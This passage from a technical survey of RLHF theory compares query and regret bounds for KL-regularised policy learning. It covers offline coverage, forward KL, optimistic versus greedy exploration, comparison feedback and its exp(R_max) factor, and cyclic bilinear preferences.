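is enough. Here D²_π* is the average of D²(x,y) over responses from π*. In the two-response example D² is 10,000, because the rare response is so hard to learn about, but D²_π* is about 1, because π* hardly ever gives it. The name for this weaker requirement is single-policy coverage: the data only have to cover the optimal policy. The earlier offline proof by Xiong and colleagues needed only this kind of coverage too, but it averaged the margin instead of its square, and so arrived at d/ε².

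Qingyue Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order C·log N/(βε) on the number of scores needed, where C is the coverage coefficient. With a fixed dataset, the factor of C is therefore unavoidable. Collecting a second batch lets the two-stage method use provably fewer scores, for small enough ε, than any algorithm limited to data from π_ref. The offline upper and lower bounds do not quite match, because the upper bound contains D²_π* and the lower bound contains C, and neither quantity bounds the other up to a constant in general.

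### Matching bounds for finitely many prompts and responses

Ji and colleagues closed the gap between the offline bounds for problems with S prompts, A responses and no feature map. In terms of query counts, as Ji and colleagues state it, the answer up to logarithms is

- SAC/(βε) when β is above about ε, and
- SAC/ε² when β is below about ε.

With S = 100, A = 10, C = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is 5 million scores at β = 0.1 and 50 million at β = 0.005, ignoring constants and logarithms.

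The upper bound depends on how often each prompt-response pair is scored. A pair that appears in the data with probability q gets about nq scores, so its squared margin is about 1/(nq). Averaging the squared margins under π* gives the sum of π*/π_ref over all pairs, divided by n. The sum has SA terms, each at most C, so the average is at most SAC/n. Dividing by β gives the fast rate. Averaging the margin itself gives the slow rate, √(SAC/n). The earlier algorithm's bound was worse by a further factor of SA because its margins had to hold for an entire class of reward functions at once.

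The proof that this many scores are necessary uses two different hard problems. Under a strong penalty, π* spreads its probability over many responses, so the learner has to know all of their rewards. The hard problem for this case gives a constant fraction of the responses a reward slightly above or slightly below 1/2, chosen independently for each. A learner with too little data gets many of these wrong, and each error adds to its loss.

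When the KL penalty is weak, only the best responses matter. The usual construction has one hidden best response and gives a lower bound that is too small by a factor of A. When π_ref is uniform and a single response is best, C is close to A. Adding responses makes the problem harder, but C grows by the same amount, so this construction cannot establish a separate factor of A.

Ji and colleagues instead let a third of the responses tie for best. With a uniform π_ref, C then levels off at 3, however many responses there are. A learner with n scores still loses about √(A/n), because it cannot reliably tell good responses from bad ones. More ties make a good response easier to find but also reduce C, and a fraction of one third gives the strongest bound.

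The lower bounds require at least three responses per prompt, a coefficient β below about 0.36 in the strong-penalty case, and a limit on C that depends on β. The result also treats responses as unrelated to one another, so it cannot be used directly to estimate how much data a language model needs, since SA would be extremely large. Ji and colleagues leave linear and more general reward classes to future work.

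### How coverage brings in an exponential

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, C can grow as fast as exp(1/β), so SAC/(βε) can grow much faster than 1/β. The strong-penalty lower bound of Ji and colleagues holds for any C between 2 and exp(1/(4β)), so C can be 148 at β = 0.05 and 22,000 at β = 0.025. The number of scores needed by a learner with a fixed dataset can therefore grow exponentially in 1/β. In general, the growth can be kept to a power of 1/β only if the learner can choose which responses to have scored.

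For any particular reference policy, C eventually levels off, as it does in the running example. D²_π* equals C in that example, so the table uses C in the fixed-dataset bound. It sets ε = 0.001 and omits constants and logarithms.

| β | C | Fixed dataset, C/(βε) | Two batches, D²/β² + 1/(βε) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 146 | 730,000 | 255,000 |
| 0.1 | 6,900 | 69 million | 1.01 million |
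| 0.05 | 10,000 | 200 million | 4.02 million |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the fixed-dataset bound by about 95, and only a factor of two comes from the 1/β in the formula. Halving β again, to 0.05, multiplies the bound by about three.

These are worst-case guarantees, and the last row is very pessimistic for this example. At β = 0.05, π* almost always outputs y*, and would still do so if y* had a somewhat lower reward. An error of 0.2 in that reward leaves the suboptimality below 0.001. About 25 scores for y* are enough for that accuracy, and collecting them takes about 250,000 draws from π_ref instead of 200 million. At β = 0.1, the policy is much more sensitive to the reward, and a fixed dataset does need around 10 million draws.

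### Fast rates under other penalties

The results so far use KL(π ‖ π_ref), known as reverse KL. It is one of the f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref over responses from π_ref. For reverse KL, f(t) = t·log t. Qingyue Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper also covers functions f whose curvature is at least a positive constant α, such as (t − 1)² for the chi-squared divergence. For these penalties, log N/(αβε) queries are enough, with a matching lower bound, and neither bound includes a coverage coefficient.

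Forward KL, or KL(π_ref ‖ π), is a harder test because its curvature has no such minimum. Here f(t) = −log t. This penalty is large when π stops giving responses that π_ref gives, but it is nearly indifferent to π adding probability to a rare response. The best policy has the form

π*(y|x) = β·π_ref(y|x)/(λ_x − r(x,y)),

where λ_x is a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. In the running example this policy answers y* with probability close to 1 − β, so about 50% at β = 0.5, where the reverse-KL optimum answers y* only 0.07% of the time. The same β can therefore mean very different things under the two penalties. The coverage coefficient at β = 0.5 is about 5,000, far above the reverse-KL ceiling of exp(1/β) = 7.4.

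Forward KL, like reverse KL, allows a query count that grows as 1/ε. The previous analysis of forward KL gave a count of order 1/ε². *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that pessimism reduces it to C²SA/(βε) for small enough ε. With a general reward class, the count is C·D²_π*·log N/(βε). The paper also proves a lower bound of SA/(βε) and shows that, for problems with two responses, the count is again of order 1/ε² when the penalty is weak.

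They could not simply reuse the reverse-KL proof. Under forward KL, the error along the path from π* to π̂ can rise or fall even when every estimate is too low, so there is no guarantee that it is largest at π*. Their proof avoids the path. It bounds the suboptimality by half of itself plus a term in the squared error, and then rearranges to get

suboptimality ≤ (2/β)·Σ_y (π*(y)²/π_ref(y))·Δ(y)²

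for a single prompt. Compared with an average under π*, each squared error has an extra weight of π*/π_ref, which can be as large as C. This is where the second factor of C comes from.

The powers of C in the upper bounds depend on the curvature of f at a probability ratio of t. The curvature is constant for chi-squared, whose bound has no factor of C, 1/t for reverse KL, whose bound has one, and 1/t² for forward KL, whose bound has two. The lower bound for forward KL uses a uniform reference policy and problems in which C is a constant, so it is still unknown whether a learner needs C² times as many scores or whether a better algorithm or proof could remove a factor of C.

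## Queries needed when the learner chooses what to explore

The two-batch method changes its sampling policy once, while an online learner can change it after every score and so search for responses that π_ref rarely gives. If the learner deliberately tries responses whose quality is still uncertain, the number of scores it needs no longer depends on how well π_ref covers good responses. Without this exploration, the number can grow exponentially in 1/β.

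Theorems about online learners usually bound the cumulative regularised regret. In each round t, the learner receives a prompt, draws one response from its current policy π_t and gets a score. The regret is the total suboptimality of the policies it has used so far:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [J_β(π*) − J_β(π_t)], summed over rounds 1 to T.

A regret bound also gives a query count. If the learner stops after T rounds and outputs one of its T policies at random, the expected suboptimality is Regret(T)/T. To reach an expected suboptimality of ε, a learner with regret B·log T therefore needs at most about B/ε queries, up to a logarithm, which is the fast rate. With regret B·√T, the count is about B²/ε², which is the slow rate. A low query count doesn't imply low regret, because a method can use poor policies while it searches for a good one.

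### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Optimistic exploration means treating each uncertain response as if it were about as good as the data allow. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the penalised objective with an algorithm called KL-UCB (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"). Each round has four steps:

1. Receive a prompt, draw a response from the current policy and request a score.
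2. Fit a reward function r̂ to all the scores so far by least squares.
3. Compute a bonus b(x,y) that is large wherever the scores leave the reward uncertain.
4. Make the next policy proportional to π_ref·exp((r̂ + b)/β).

The bonus depends on a measure of uncertainty:

U(x,y) = max |r₁(x,y) − r₂(x,y)| / √(λ + Σ_i (r₁(x_i,y_i) − r₂(x_i,y_i))²)

The maximum is over pairs of reward functions in the class, the sum is over past queries, and λ is a positive constant. U is large when two reward functions nearly agree on past queries but differ on (x,y). For linear rewards, this happens when the features of (x,y) point in a direction that past queries have hardly covered. The bonus b is U times a confidence radius, capped at 1. The radius is large enough that, with high probability, r̂ + b is at least the true reward everywhere.

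In the running example, suppose β = 0.1 and the learner has never scored y*. Every other response has φ = 0, so all the candidate reward functions agree on it and its bonus is 0. The candidates disagree completely about y*, so its bonus is 1. If r̂ starts at 0, the next policy produces y* 69% of the time, and the learner gets a score for it within a round or two. If y* were worthless, this policy would lose about 0.57 per round until the learner used the scores to correct the mistake. This approach saves only reward queries, because finding y* by sampling from π_ref still takes about 10,000 draws.

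### Why the regret is logarithmic

When r̂ + b overestimates every reward, the mean squared error along the path from π* to π_t is largest at π_t, as explained earlier. The loss in one round is therefore at most (1/β)·E_π_t[(r̂ + b − r)²], which is at most (4/β)·E_π_t[b²]. This bound is large only when π_t favours responses with large bonuses. The learner draws its next response from π_t, so it tends to score those responses, which shrinks their bonuses.

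The eluder dimension limits how long this can go on. It is the largest possible total of min(1, U²) over T queries, whatever the prompts and responses. Roughly, it counts how many times a new response can surprise the learner, with small surprises counted as fractions. For linear rewards it is about d·log T, because there are only d directions in which a surprise can come. The regret of KL-UCB is then at most of order

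(1/β) × eluder dimension × log N × log T,

where log N is again the log covering number. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the class contains the true reward function. It needs no assumption about coverage, and neither D² nor C appears in the bound. (The same paper proves a multi-step version.)

Older proofs for optimistic algorithms summed the bonuses rather than their squares. If the squares of T bonuses sum to B, the bonuses can sum to as much as √(TB), which gives regret of order √T. This weaker bound is still useful when β is very small, because it doesn't contain 1/β. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) prove in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* that KL-UCB satisfies both bounds, so its regret is at most the smaller of the two.

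### A nearly tight result for K responses

In March 2026, Ji and colleagues found the order of the regret, up to logarithmic factors, for a single prompt with K possible responses and no feature map. For a response with n scores, their version of KL-UCB adds a bonus of √(2·log(TK/δ)/n) to the average score, where δ is the allowed probability of failure, and then limits the sum to between 0 and 1.

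When the learner has given a response n times, its squared bonus is of order (log T)/n. The squared bonuses for that response add up to about log T × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which is at most of order log²T. Summing over K responses and dividing by β gives a bound of order (K/β)·log²T.

This calculation counts only the responses the learner gave, but the loss in a round is an average over all the responses its policy could have given. A standard inequality bounds the difference by about √T, which is much larger than a logarithmic bound. The difference has a small variance once most responses have many scores, so Ji and colleagues apply a sharper inequality separately for each possible size of the variance. This adds only lower-order terms.

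Their upper bounds on the regret are, up to logarithms in K and 1/δ,

- (K/β)·log²T when 1/β is at most √(T/K), and
- √(KT·log T) when 1/β is larger.

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Every algorithm has regret of at least order (K/β)·log(β²T/K) on some problem under the stronger penalty, and the lower bound under the weaker one is √(KT)/log K.

Take K = 100 and T = 1,000,000. Then √(T/K) is 100, and the change comes at β = 0.01. If the learner spreads its queries evenly, each response gets 10,000 scores, so its average is accurate to about 0.01. The change therefore comes where the typical reward error equals β, as it did in the earlier two-response example. Without logarithms and constants, the bounds are:

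| β | K/β | √(KT) | Smaller bound, per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Reducing the KL coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the regret ten times larger. Reducing β further does not change the regret, because the problem has become an ordinary bandit problem.

The logarithms are large at this size, though. With log T at about 13.8, log²T is about 191, and the fast upper bound at β = 0.1 is about 191,000. The slow upper bound, √(KT·log T), holds for every β and is only about 37,000. Ignoring constants, the fast upper bound is smaller only when β is above about 0.5. The lower bound at β = 0.1 is 4,600. The change at β = 0.01 is correct for growth rates, but it can't be used to predict where a learner with a million queries would start to benefit from the penalty.

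Ji and colleagues suspect that the remaining log T factor between the bounds comes from the upper bound, which has to hold with high probability in all T rounds at once. They suggest that analyzing the average regret of an algorithm that is already optimal without a penalty might remove it.

### Why K appears in the lower bound

In the standard hard problem for bandits, one of K responses is better than the rest by a small gap Δ, of order √(K/T). This problem gives the correct lower bound when the KL penalty is weak. Under a strong penalty and a uniform π_ref, every good policy stays close to uniform and chooses the better response only about 1/K of the time. A learner that fails to find this response loses about Δ²/(βK) per round, so its total loss over T rounds is about 1/β, which does not depend on K.

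Ji and colleagues instead make half of the responses uncertain, much as in their hard problem for fixed datasets. Each mistake still adds about Δ²/(βK) to the loss, but the learner now makes on the order of K mistakes. After t rounds, the hardest gap to detect is √(K/t), so the loss in that round is about K/(βt). Summing over T rounds gives (K/β)·log T.

The hardest gap shrinks as t grows, but the rewards in a bandit problem must stay the same throughout. Drawing the rewards from a continuous range solves this problem, because at every stage of learning the range contains pairs of rewards that are just too close to tell apart. The argument also shows that any learner needs at least on the order of K/(βε) queries to find a policy with suboptimality ε. A regret lower bound does not generally imply this result.

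### Exploring without a bonus

The bonus is hard to compute for a language model because it compares pairs of reward functions on every possible response. Popular methods leave it out. Foster and colleagues call Online DPO's exploration passive because the method tries a new response only when its current policy happens to generate one.

They report a lower bound from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* on what this costs. Even when d and ε are constants, Online DPO can need at least of order

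min{C, exp(R_max/β)}

reward queries. This minimum is simply C, which never exceeds the exponential. The same paper's own algorithm, XPO, adds a bonus to the training loss of Online DPO, and its query count has no coverage factor.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reach an apparently opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their greedy algorithm draws one response from its current policy and one from π_ref, obtains a comparison of the two, refits the reward by maximum likelihood and puts the estimate into the closed form. It uses no exploration bonus, yet its regret is logarithmic in T.

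The proof relies on the fact that, with the KL penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate policy gives each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times as often as π_ref does. No response is therefore absent from the data. Without a penalty, the best policy may always give one response, and data from a different policy may never include it.

The limited ratio is also why the bound is weak. Wu and colleagues focus on how regret grows with T, and their theorems contain a factor of exp(1/β). Wang and colleagues traced the constants through the proof and found a factor of (1/β)·exp(2/β) for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

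Wang and colleagues then removed the eluder dimension from the greedy bound. For scores, their argument goes as follows:

- The loss in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of r̂ under some policy on the path from π* to π_t.
- That policy gives no response more than exp(2/β) times as often as any policy the learner used before.
- The squared errors under the earlier policies add up to at most a constant times log(NT/δ). The average over t − 1 earlier rounds is therefore of order log(NT/δ)/(t − 1).

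Multiplying these together and adding up over rounds gives regret of order (1/β)·exp(2/β)·log T·log(NT/δ).

### How the two results fit together

The logarithm describes growth in T for a fixed β. The time a learner needs to find a good response by chance does not depend on T, so it is part of the constant that multiplies the logarithm, and that constant can be exponential in 1/β.

In the running example, suppose a greedy learner receives scores and assumes that y* has a score of 0 until it sees y*. Its policy stays at π_ref for 10,000 rounds on average, and each of these rounds adds the suboptimality of π_ref to the regret. The table compares the regret from these rounds with the factor in the greedy bound.

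| β | Coverage coefficient | Regret before y* first appears | (1/β)·exp(2/β) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2 | 109 |
| 0.2 | 146 | 28 | 110,000 |
| 0.1 | 6,900 | 1,160 | 4.9 billion |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 5,400 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

The greedy bound is far too pessimistic for this problem. At β = 0.1, it exceeds the most regret a learner could accumulate in a billion rounds, so its logarithmic growth is of no practical use.

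Wu and colleagues leave open whether an exponential factor is necessary, but a small change to the example suggests that one is. Let π_ref give y* with probability exp(−1/β), so that Z is about 2 and π_ref has suboptimality of about 0.69β. The greedy learner takes exp(1/β) rounds on average to first sample y*, and its total regret is about 0.69·β·exp(1/β). An optimistic learner answers y* about half the time from the start. The worst-case factor for this kind of greedy learner is therefore between exp(1/β) and exp(2/β), ignoring powers of β.

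Greedy sampling can have the better guarantee when the KL penalty is strong. Wang and colleagues show that this happens when exp(2/β)·log T is below the eluder dimension. For linear rewards, the eluder dimension is about d·log T, so the condition is roughly β > 2/log d, or β above about 0.29 when d = 1,000.

Their simulation had three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, with 5,000 rounds and ten random seeds for each of ten values of β between 2 and 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than KL-UCB under strong and moderate penalties, but KL-UCB did better once the penalty was weak enough. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods. Those simulations used only β = 1, where exp(2/β) is just 7.4, so they don't test what happens when good responses are rare.

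### Whether the cost grows as d or d²

For linear rewards, the eluder dimension and the log covering number are each about d, up to logarithmic factors, so KL-UCB's bound is of order d²/β for regret and d²/(βε) for queries. Foster and colleagues give XPO's query count as d²/ε². For their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, they say only that the count is polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε.

The best general lower bound is smaller. The problem with K separate responses is a linear problem with d = K if each response's features are a list of K numbers, with a 1 in that response's position and 0 elsewhere. The result of Ji and colleagues therefore implies that some linear problems require regret of order d/β and d/(βε) queries, up to logarithms. On these problems, the 2025 bound for KL-UCB is (K²/β)·log²T, which is too large by a factor of K.

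The extra factor comes from the confidence radius. In the general analysis, the radius has to be valid for every reward function in the class at once, so its square is about log N, or d. With K separate responses, each average only has to be accurate for its own response, so the squared radius needs to be only about log K, instead of K, for all K averages to be accurate at once.

Some linear problems need more than order d queries. In ordinary linear bandits, with no penalty and a large set of responses, regret must be of order d√T, which means about d²/ε² queries. The standard hard problem shows what the penalty changes. In it, each response consists of d choices, each +1 or −1. The reward is a constant plus the sum of θ_i times choice i, where each θ_i is Δ or −Δ, unknown to the learner. Scores have noise of size 1, so if Δ is about 1/√T, a learner with T scores gets a constant fraction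 of the d signs of θ wrong.

Without a penalty, each wrong choice loses 2Δ. The total loss is about d/√T, and setting it equal to ε gives d²/ε² queries. With the penalty and a uniform π_ref, the optimal policy makes each of the d choices independently, so the problem splits into d two-response problems, each with a gap of 2Δ. When Δ is well below β, the earlier formula for two responses in the wrong order gives a loss of about 2Δ²/β for each wrong sign. The total loss is then of order d/(βT), and setting it equal to ε gives d/(βε) queries.

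For example, let d = 100, β = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, so that Δ = 0.001. A learner that gets every sign wrong loses 0.2 per round without the penalty and 0.002 with it. The d²/ε² count applies again only when Δ is above β, which means the target ε is above about dβ. Proving that d² is necessary for smaller targets would require a different hard problem.

Two upper bounds are already linear in d under extra conditions. With log N ≈ d, the greedy bound of Wang and colleagues becomes d·exp(2/β)/β, up to logarithms, which is linear in d when β is fixed. At d = 1,000 and β = 0.5, it is 55 times the lower bound, compared with 1,000 times for the KL-UCB bound. At this d, the greedy bound is worse than the KL-UCB bound when β is below about 0.29.

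The other is the bound for the two-batch method. If π_ref covers the features well enough that D² is about d, the method needs about d²/β² + d/(βε) scores. The d² term does not depend on ε, so for ε below β/d the count is linear in d. If there is only one prompt and the learner can choose any responses, it could get D² = d by choosing its first batch with standard experimental design. The same proof should then apply, although the published theorem covers only a first batch sampled from π_ref.

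When β is small, there are many prompts, and the reference policy has poor coverage, the best known upper bound is still d²/(βε) and the best known lower bound is d/(βε). Ji and colleagues list linear rewards as future work, and a search of papers up to early October 2026 found no later result that closes this gap.

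## What changes when the feedback is a comparison

Most of the bounds so far assume that the feedback is a score. Using comparisons instead doesn't change the dependence on β and ε, but it can multiply the number of queries by a factor of order exp(R_max). Whether the learner can avoid this factor depends largely on which pairs it sends to the judge.

### What one label reveals

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), where u = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) is the reward difference. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves u unchanged, so the constant cannot be estimated from the labels, but π* does not depend on it. Zhao and colleagues therefore define their coverage coefficient D² for comparisons so that it excludes any error that is the same for every response to a prompt.

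The Bradley–Terry model also fixes the unit of reward. A difference of 1 always means that the better response is preferred 73% of the time, so the size of R_max matters in itself. With scores, multiplying the rewards, the noise, β and ε by ten changes only the units.

To see how much a label reveals about u, suppose the learner requests n labels on the same pair. Each label is 0 or 1 with variance σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is also the slope σ′(u) of the logistic curve. The observed win rate therefore has an error of about √(σ′(u)/n). Dividing by the slope turns this into an error in u of about 1/√(n·σ′(u)), so an accuracy of a takes about

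n = 1/(a²·σ′(u)) labels, where 1/σ′(u) = exp(u) + 2 + exp(−u).

| Reward difference | Better response wins | 1/σ′(u) | Labels for an error of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 510 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 2.2 million |

With scores that have noise of size 1, every row would need 100 queries. At a difference of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the 2.2 million labels include about 100 such wins. Almost all the information about the size of the difference comes from those wins.

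A pair is also uninformative when its two responses have the same features. In the running example, only about one pair in 5,000 from π_ref compares y* with another response. The label on every other pair is a fair coin flip whatever θ* is. Since 5,000 pairs take 10,000 draws, finding y* takes as many draws as it did with scores.

### How the factor enters the query counts

The comparison version of the two-stage method fits the reward by maximum likelihood instead of least squares. Zhao and colleagues prove that it reaches suboptimality of order ε when

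m is of order exp(R_max)·(D²/β²)·log N, and n is of order exp(R_max)·(1/(βε))·log N.

Coverage is still an added term in the sample requirement, not a multiplier, and the fast rate still holds. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, D² = 10 and ε = 0.01, each batch needed 1,000 scores, ignoring constants and log N. With comparisons, each batch needs about 2,700 labels at R_max = 1, 148,000 at R_max = 5 and 22 million at R_max = 10.

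Zhao and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to the non-linearity of the logistic curve and note that it is common in the literature. Maximum likelihood makes the predicted win probabilities accurate on pairs like those in the data, but the policy depends on reward differences. The usual proof converts errors in win probabilities into errors in reward differences using the smallest slope the curve could have at any pair, which is about exp(−R_max). It applies this worst case to every pair, even if most pairs in the data have similar rewards.

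Their lower bound for scores, of order min{log N/(βε), log N/ε²}, holds in the same form for comparisons, so comparisons cannot improve the dependence on β or ε. But the bound does not contain R_max, so it does not show that the exponential factor is necessary. A bound of this form can be proved using a hard problem with small reward gaps. When two responses differ by c, with c well below 1, the better one wins with probability of about 1/2 + c/4, and identifying it takes on the order of 1/c² labels, as it does with scores. The logistic curve is steep at such small gaps, so the problem has no saturated labels, which would increase the number of labels needed. The two-stage bound is therefore tight in β and ε when R_max is a constant and ε is small enough for the second batch to dominate. As R_max grows, the ratio between the two bounds grows as exp(R_max).

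### Choosing pairs of similar quality

Suppose a prompt has two good responses, with rewards 10 and 9, and a bad one with reward 0. If the learner compares each good response only with the bad one, the good responses win 99.995% and 99.988% of the time, and telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 220,000 labels in total. If it compares the two good responses with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 labels are enough.

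Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, build an algorithm on this observation. They criticise the common practice of drawing one response from the current policy and the other from π_ref. Once the current policy is much better than π_ref it wins nearly every comparison, even if it is still far from optimal. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* had left open whether any online method could avoid the exponential. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, does so by replacing the opponent in stages:

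1. Choose a sampler to supply the second response in every pair. The first sampler is π_ref.
2. For T rounds, draw the first response from the current policy and the second from the sampler, request a label, and refit. The training objective includes a bonus for policies with a high predicted win rate against the sampler.
3. Make the resulting policy the new sampler and return to step 2, for about R_max stages in all.

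The bonus in step 2 rewards winning rather than reward itself, so each stage limits how far the policy's win rate falls below the best possible one. A lemma converts this limit into one on reward. If a response is at most 1 better than the sampler's response, its shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability. While the sampler is too far behind for the lemma to apply, the best response wins almost every time, so a policy with nearly the same win rate must be better than the sampler by at least a constant amount. Each stage therefore narrows the gap until the lemma applies.

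The resulting query count is of order d·R_max⁷·log|R|/ε², where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The theorem measures success in plain reward and requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, so it gives the slow rate and has no 1/(βε) version. It also assumes that the win probability itself is linear in d features of the pair, although Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general classes in an appendix. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ falls below exp(R_max) only when R_max exceeds about 21.5, where the worse response wins about once in two billion comparisons. The theorem is therefore more important for showing that polynomial growth in R_max is possible than for the count it gives.

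Their experiments mildly support the idea. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three iterations with a reward model as the judge. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for an iterative version of DPO. In a separate test of the sampler, the third iteration of DPO beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when the sampler drew both responses from the latest policy, and 89.4% when it drew one from the starting model.

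Later papers choose pairs in other ways. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) gradually restricts its queries to closely matched pairs, for which 1/σ′ is about 4. Two papers from September 2026 treat general reward classes without a KL penalty:

- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, take as the first response the one with the highest estimated reward. They choose the second to have a high estimated reward while the reward functions that still fit the data disagree about its difference from the first.
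- Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, choose both responses at once. They maximise the sum of the two estimated rewards plus the largest disagreement about the difference between them. This bonus is zero for two identical responses, which discourages pointless comparisons.

In both papers the main term of the regret, which grows as √T, has no factor exponential in the reward range, but a term that grows more slowly with T does. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards, which is true of the main term. For Zhang and colleagues the slower term is logarithmic in T and covers the rounds in which the reward estimates are still far off.

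This slower-growing term can still dominate in practice. Ignoring all other factors, a main term of √T gives 1/ε² queries, while a term of exp(R_max) gives exp(R_max)/ε. At R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, these are 10,000 and 2.2 million queries. The exponential term becomes smaller only when ε is below about 0.00005. Under a KL penalty, it might never become smaller, because the fast rate, 1/(βε), has the same dependence on ε. A leftover exp(R_max)/ε would then be larger at every ε unless β were below exp(−R_max).

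The measure of success also differs between these papers. Zhang and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues bound a regret in win probability against a fixed sampler. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same measure. SE-POPO guarantees a final policy with near-optimal reward, but not low reward regret during learning.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves a bound for penalised RLHF that is polynomial in every parameter, but at a slower rate. For a single prompt with finitely many responses, it bounds the regret by order T^((β+1)/(β+2)). Setting the average regret to ε and solving for T gives about (1/ε)^(2+β) queries, which is (1/ε)^2.1 at β = 0.1 and (1/ε)³ at β = 1. A stronger penalty therefore worsens this bound, whereas it improves the fast rate. The paper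 leaves open whether its rate is the best possible. It also proves lower bounds showing that earlier optimistic algorithms can explore inefficiently because of how they choose pairs. None of these papers proves a count of 1/(βε) with only polynomial dependence on R_max.

### Carrying results over from scores

Foster and colleagues state their results for scores, but remark that their main algorithms readily extend to comparisons because they already request feedback on two responses per prompt. Pairs suit a learner that fits a policy directly, because subtracting one reward from the other cancels the unknown Z(x) in the closed form. The learner can then work with the difference between two scores. A comparison label is a coarser observation of the same difference, and the learner can fit it with logistic regression instead of least squares.

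Under the standard argument, comparison feedback increases the number of reward queries by a factor of order exp(R_max), unless the algorithm also keeps the two responses in each pair close in quality.

Lower bounds carry over to comparisons more easily, because a learner that receives noiseless scores could produce Bradley–Terry labels itself. It would subtract one score from the other to get u, then flip a coin that lands heads with probability σ(u). Labels therefore cannot be more useful than noiseless scores, and any lower bound that holds with noiseless scores also holds with comparisons. In particular, comparisons cannot reduce the number of draws needed to find a rare response such as y*.

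### Preferences that no single reward explains

Judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can produce such a cycle, because the reward would have to fall at every step and still return to where it started. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a model that permits cycles. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is

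μ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the feature vectors of the two responses, μ is a known curve such as the logistic one, and Θ is an unknown d × d matrix. Θ is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping the responses reverses the sign of φ₁ᵀΘφ₂. Every response therefore ties with itself.

To construct a cycle, let d = 2, let A, B and C have unit feature vectors 120 degrees apart, and let the off-diagonal entries of Θ be 1.155 and −1.155. Then φ₁ᵀΘφ₂ equals 1 for the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time. Linear Bradley–Terry rewards are a special case. If one feature is the same for every response, Θ can hold θ* in that feature's row and column, which makes φ₁ᵀΘφ₂ the difference of two linear rewards.

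Without a reward to maximise, Lee and colleagues define the goal through a game between two policies. The payoff to the first is

G(π₁, π₂) = Pr(π₁ beats π₂) − β·ψ(π₁) + β·ψ(π₂),

where ψ is a penalty such as the KL divergence from π_ref. The best policy is one that earns at least 1/2 against every opponent. The gap of any other policy is 1/2 minus its payoff against its worst opponent. In the cycle with a uniform π_ref, the best policy gives each response a third of the time. A policy that always gives A has a gap of at least 0.23, because an opponent that always gives the response that beats A wins 73% of the time and incurs the same penalty.

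The learner estimates Θ and plays the equilibrium policy π̂ of the estimated game. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap of π̂ is at most a constant times (1 + 1/β) times the mean squared error of the estimate, for any strongly convex penalty. Strong convexity means that the penalty curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The earlier proof of the squared-error bound relied on the closed form for π*, which is special to KL. This one has three steps:

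- The gap of π̂ is at most the difference between its payoffs in the estimated game and in the true game, against its worst opponent. The penalties are the same in both games and cancel.
- If the opponent played exactly π̂, the result would be a tie in both games and the difference would be zero. The difference is therefore at most of order error × distance, where the distance is between π̂ and the opponent's policy, plus a term in the squared error.
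- Because the penalty is strongly convex, an opponent far from π̂ can be the worst one only if the gap is large. The squared distance is at most of order gap/β.

Together these make the gap at most of order error × √(gap/β) plus the squared error, and solving for the gap leaves error²/β.

The error in this bound is an average over responses from π̂, which the learner can sample, but it allows for the worst possible feature vector on the opponent's side. The data therefore have to cover every direction of the feature space. Lee and colleagues assume this outright: the learner has an exploration policy under which the average of φφᵀ has no eigenvalue below some C_min > 0. The greedy algorithm draws one response from π̂ and the other from the exploration policy, and its regret is at most of order

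d⁴·log²T/(β·κ·C_min) or d²·√T·log T/√(κ·C_min),

whichever is smaller, where κ is the smallest slope of μ. There is no factor exponential in 1/β. An earlier analysis of greedy sampling for general preferences, by Wu and colleagues, needed no diversity assumption but had a factor of exp(9/β), which is about 10³⁹ at β = 0.1.

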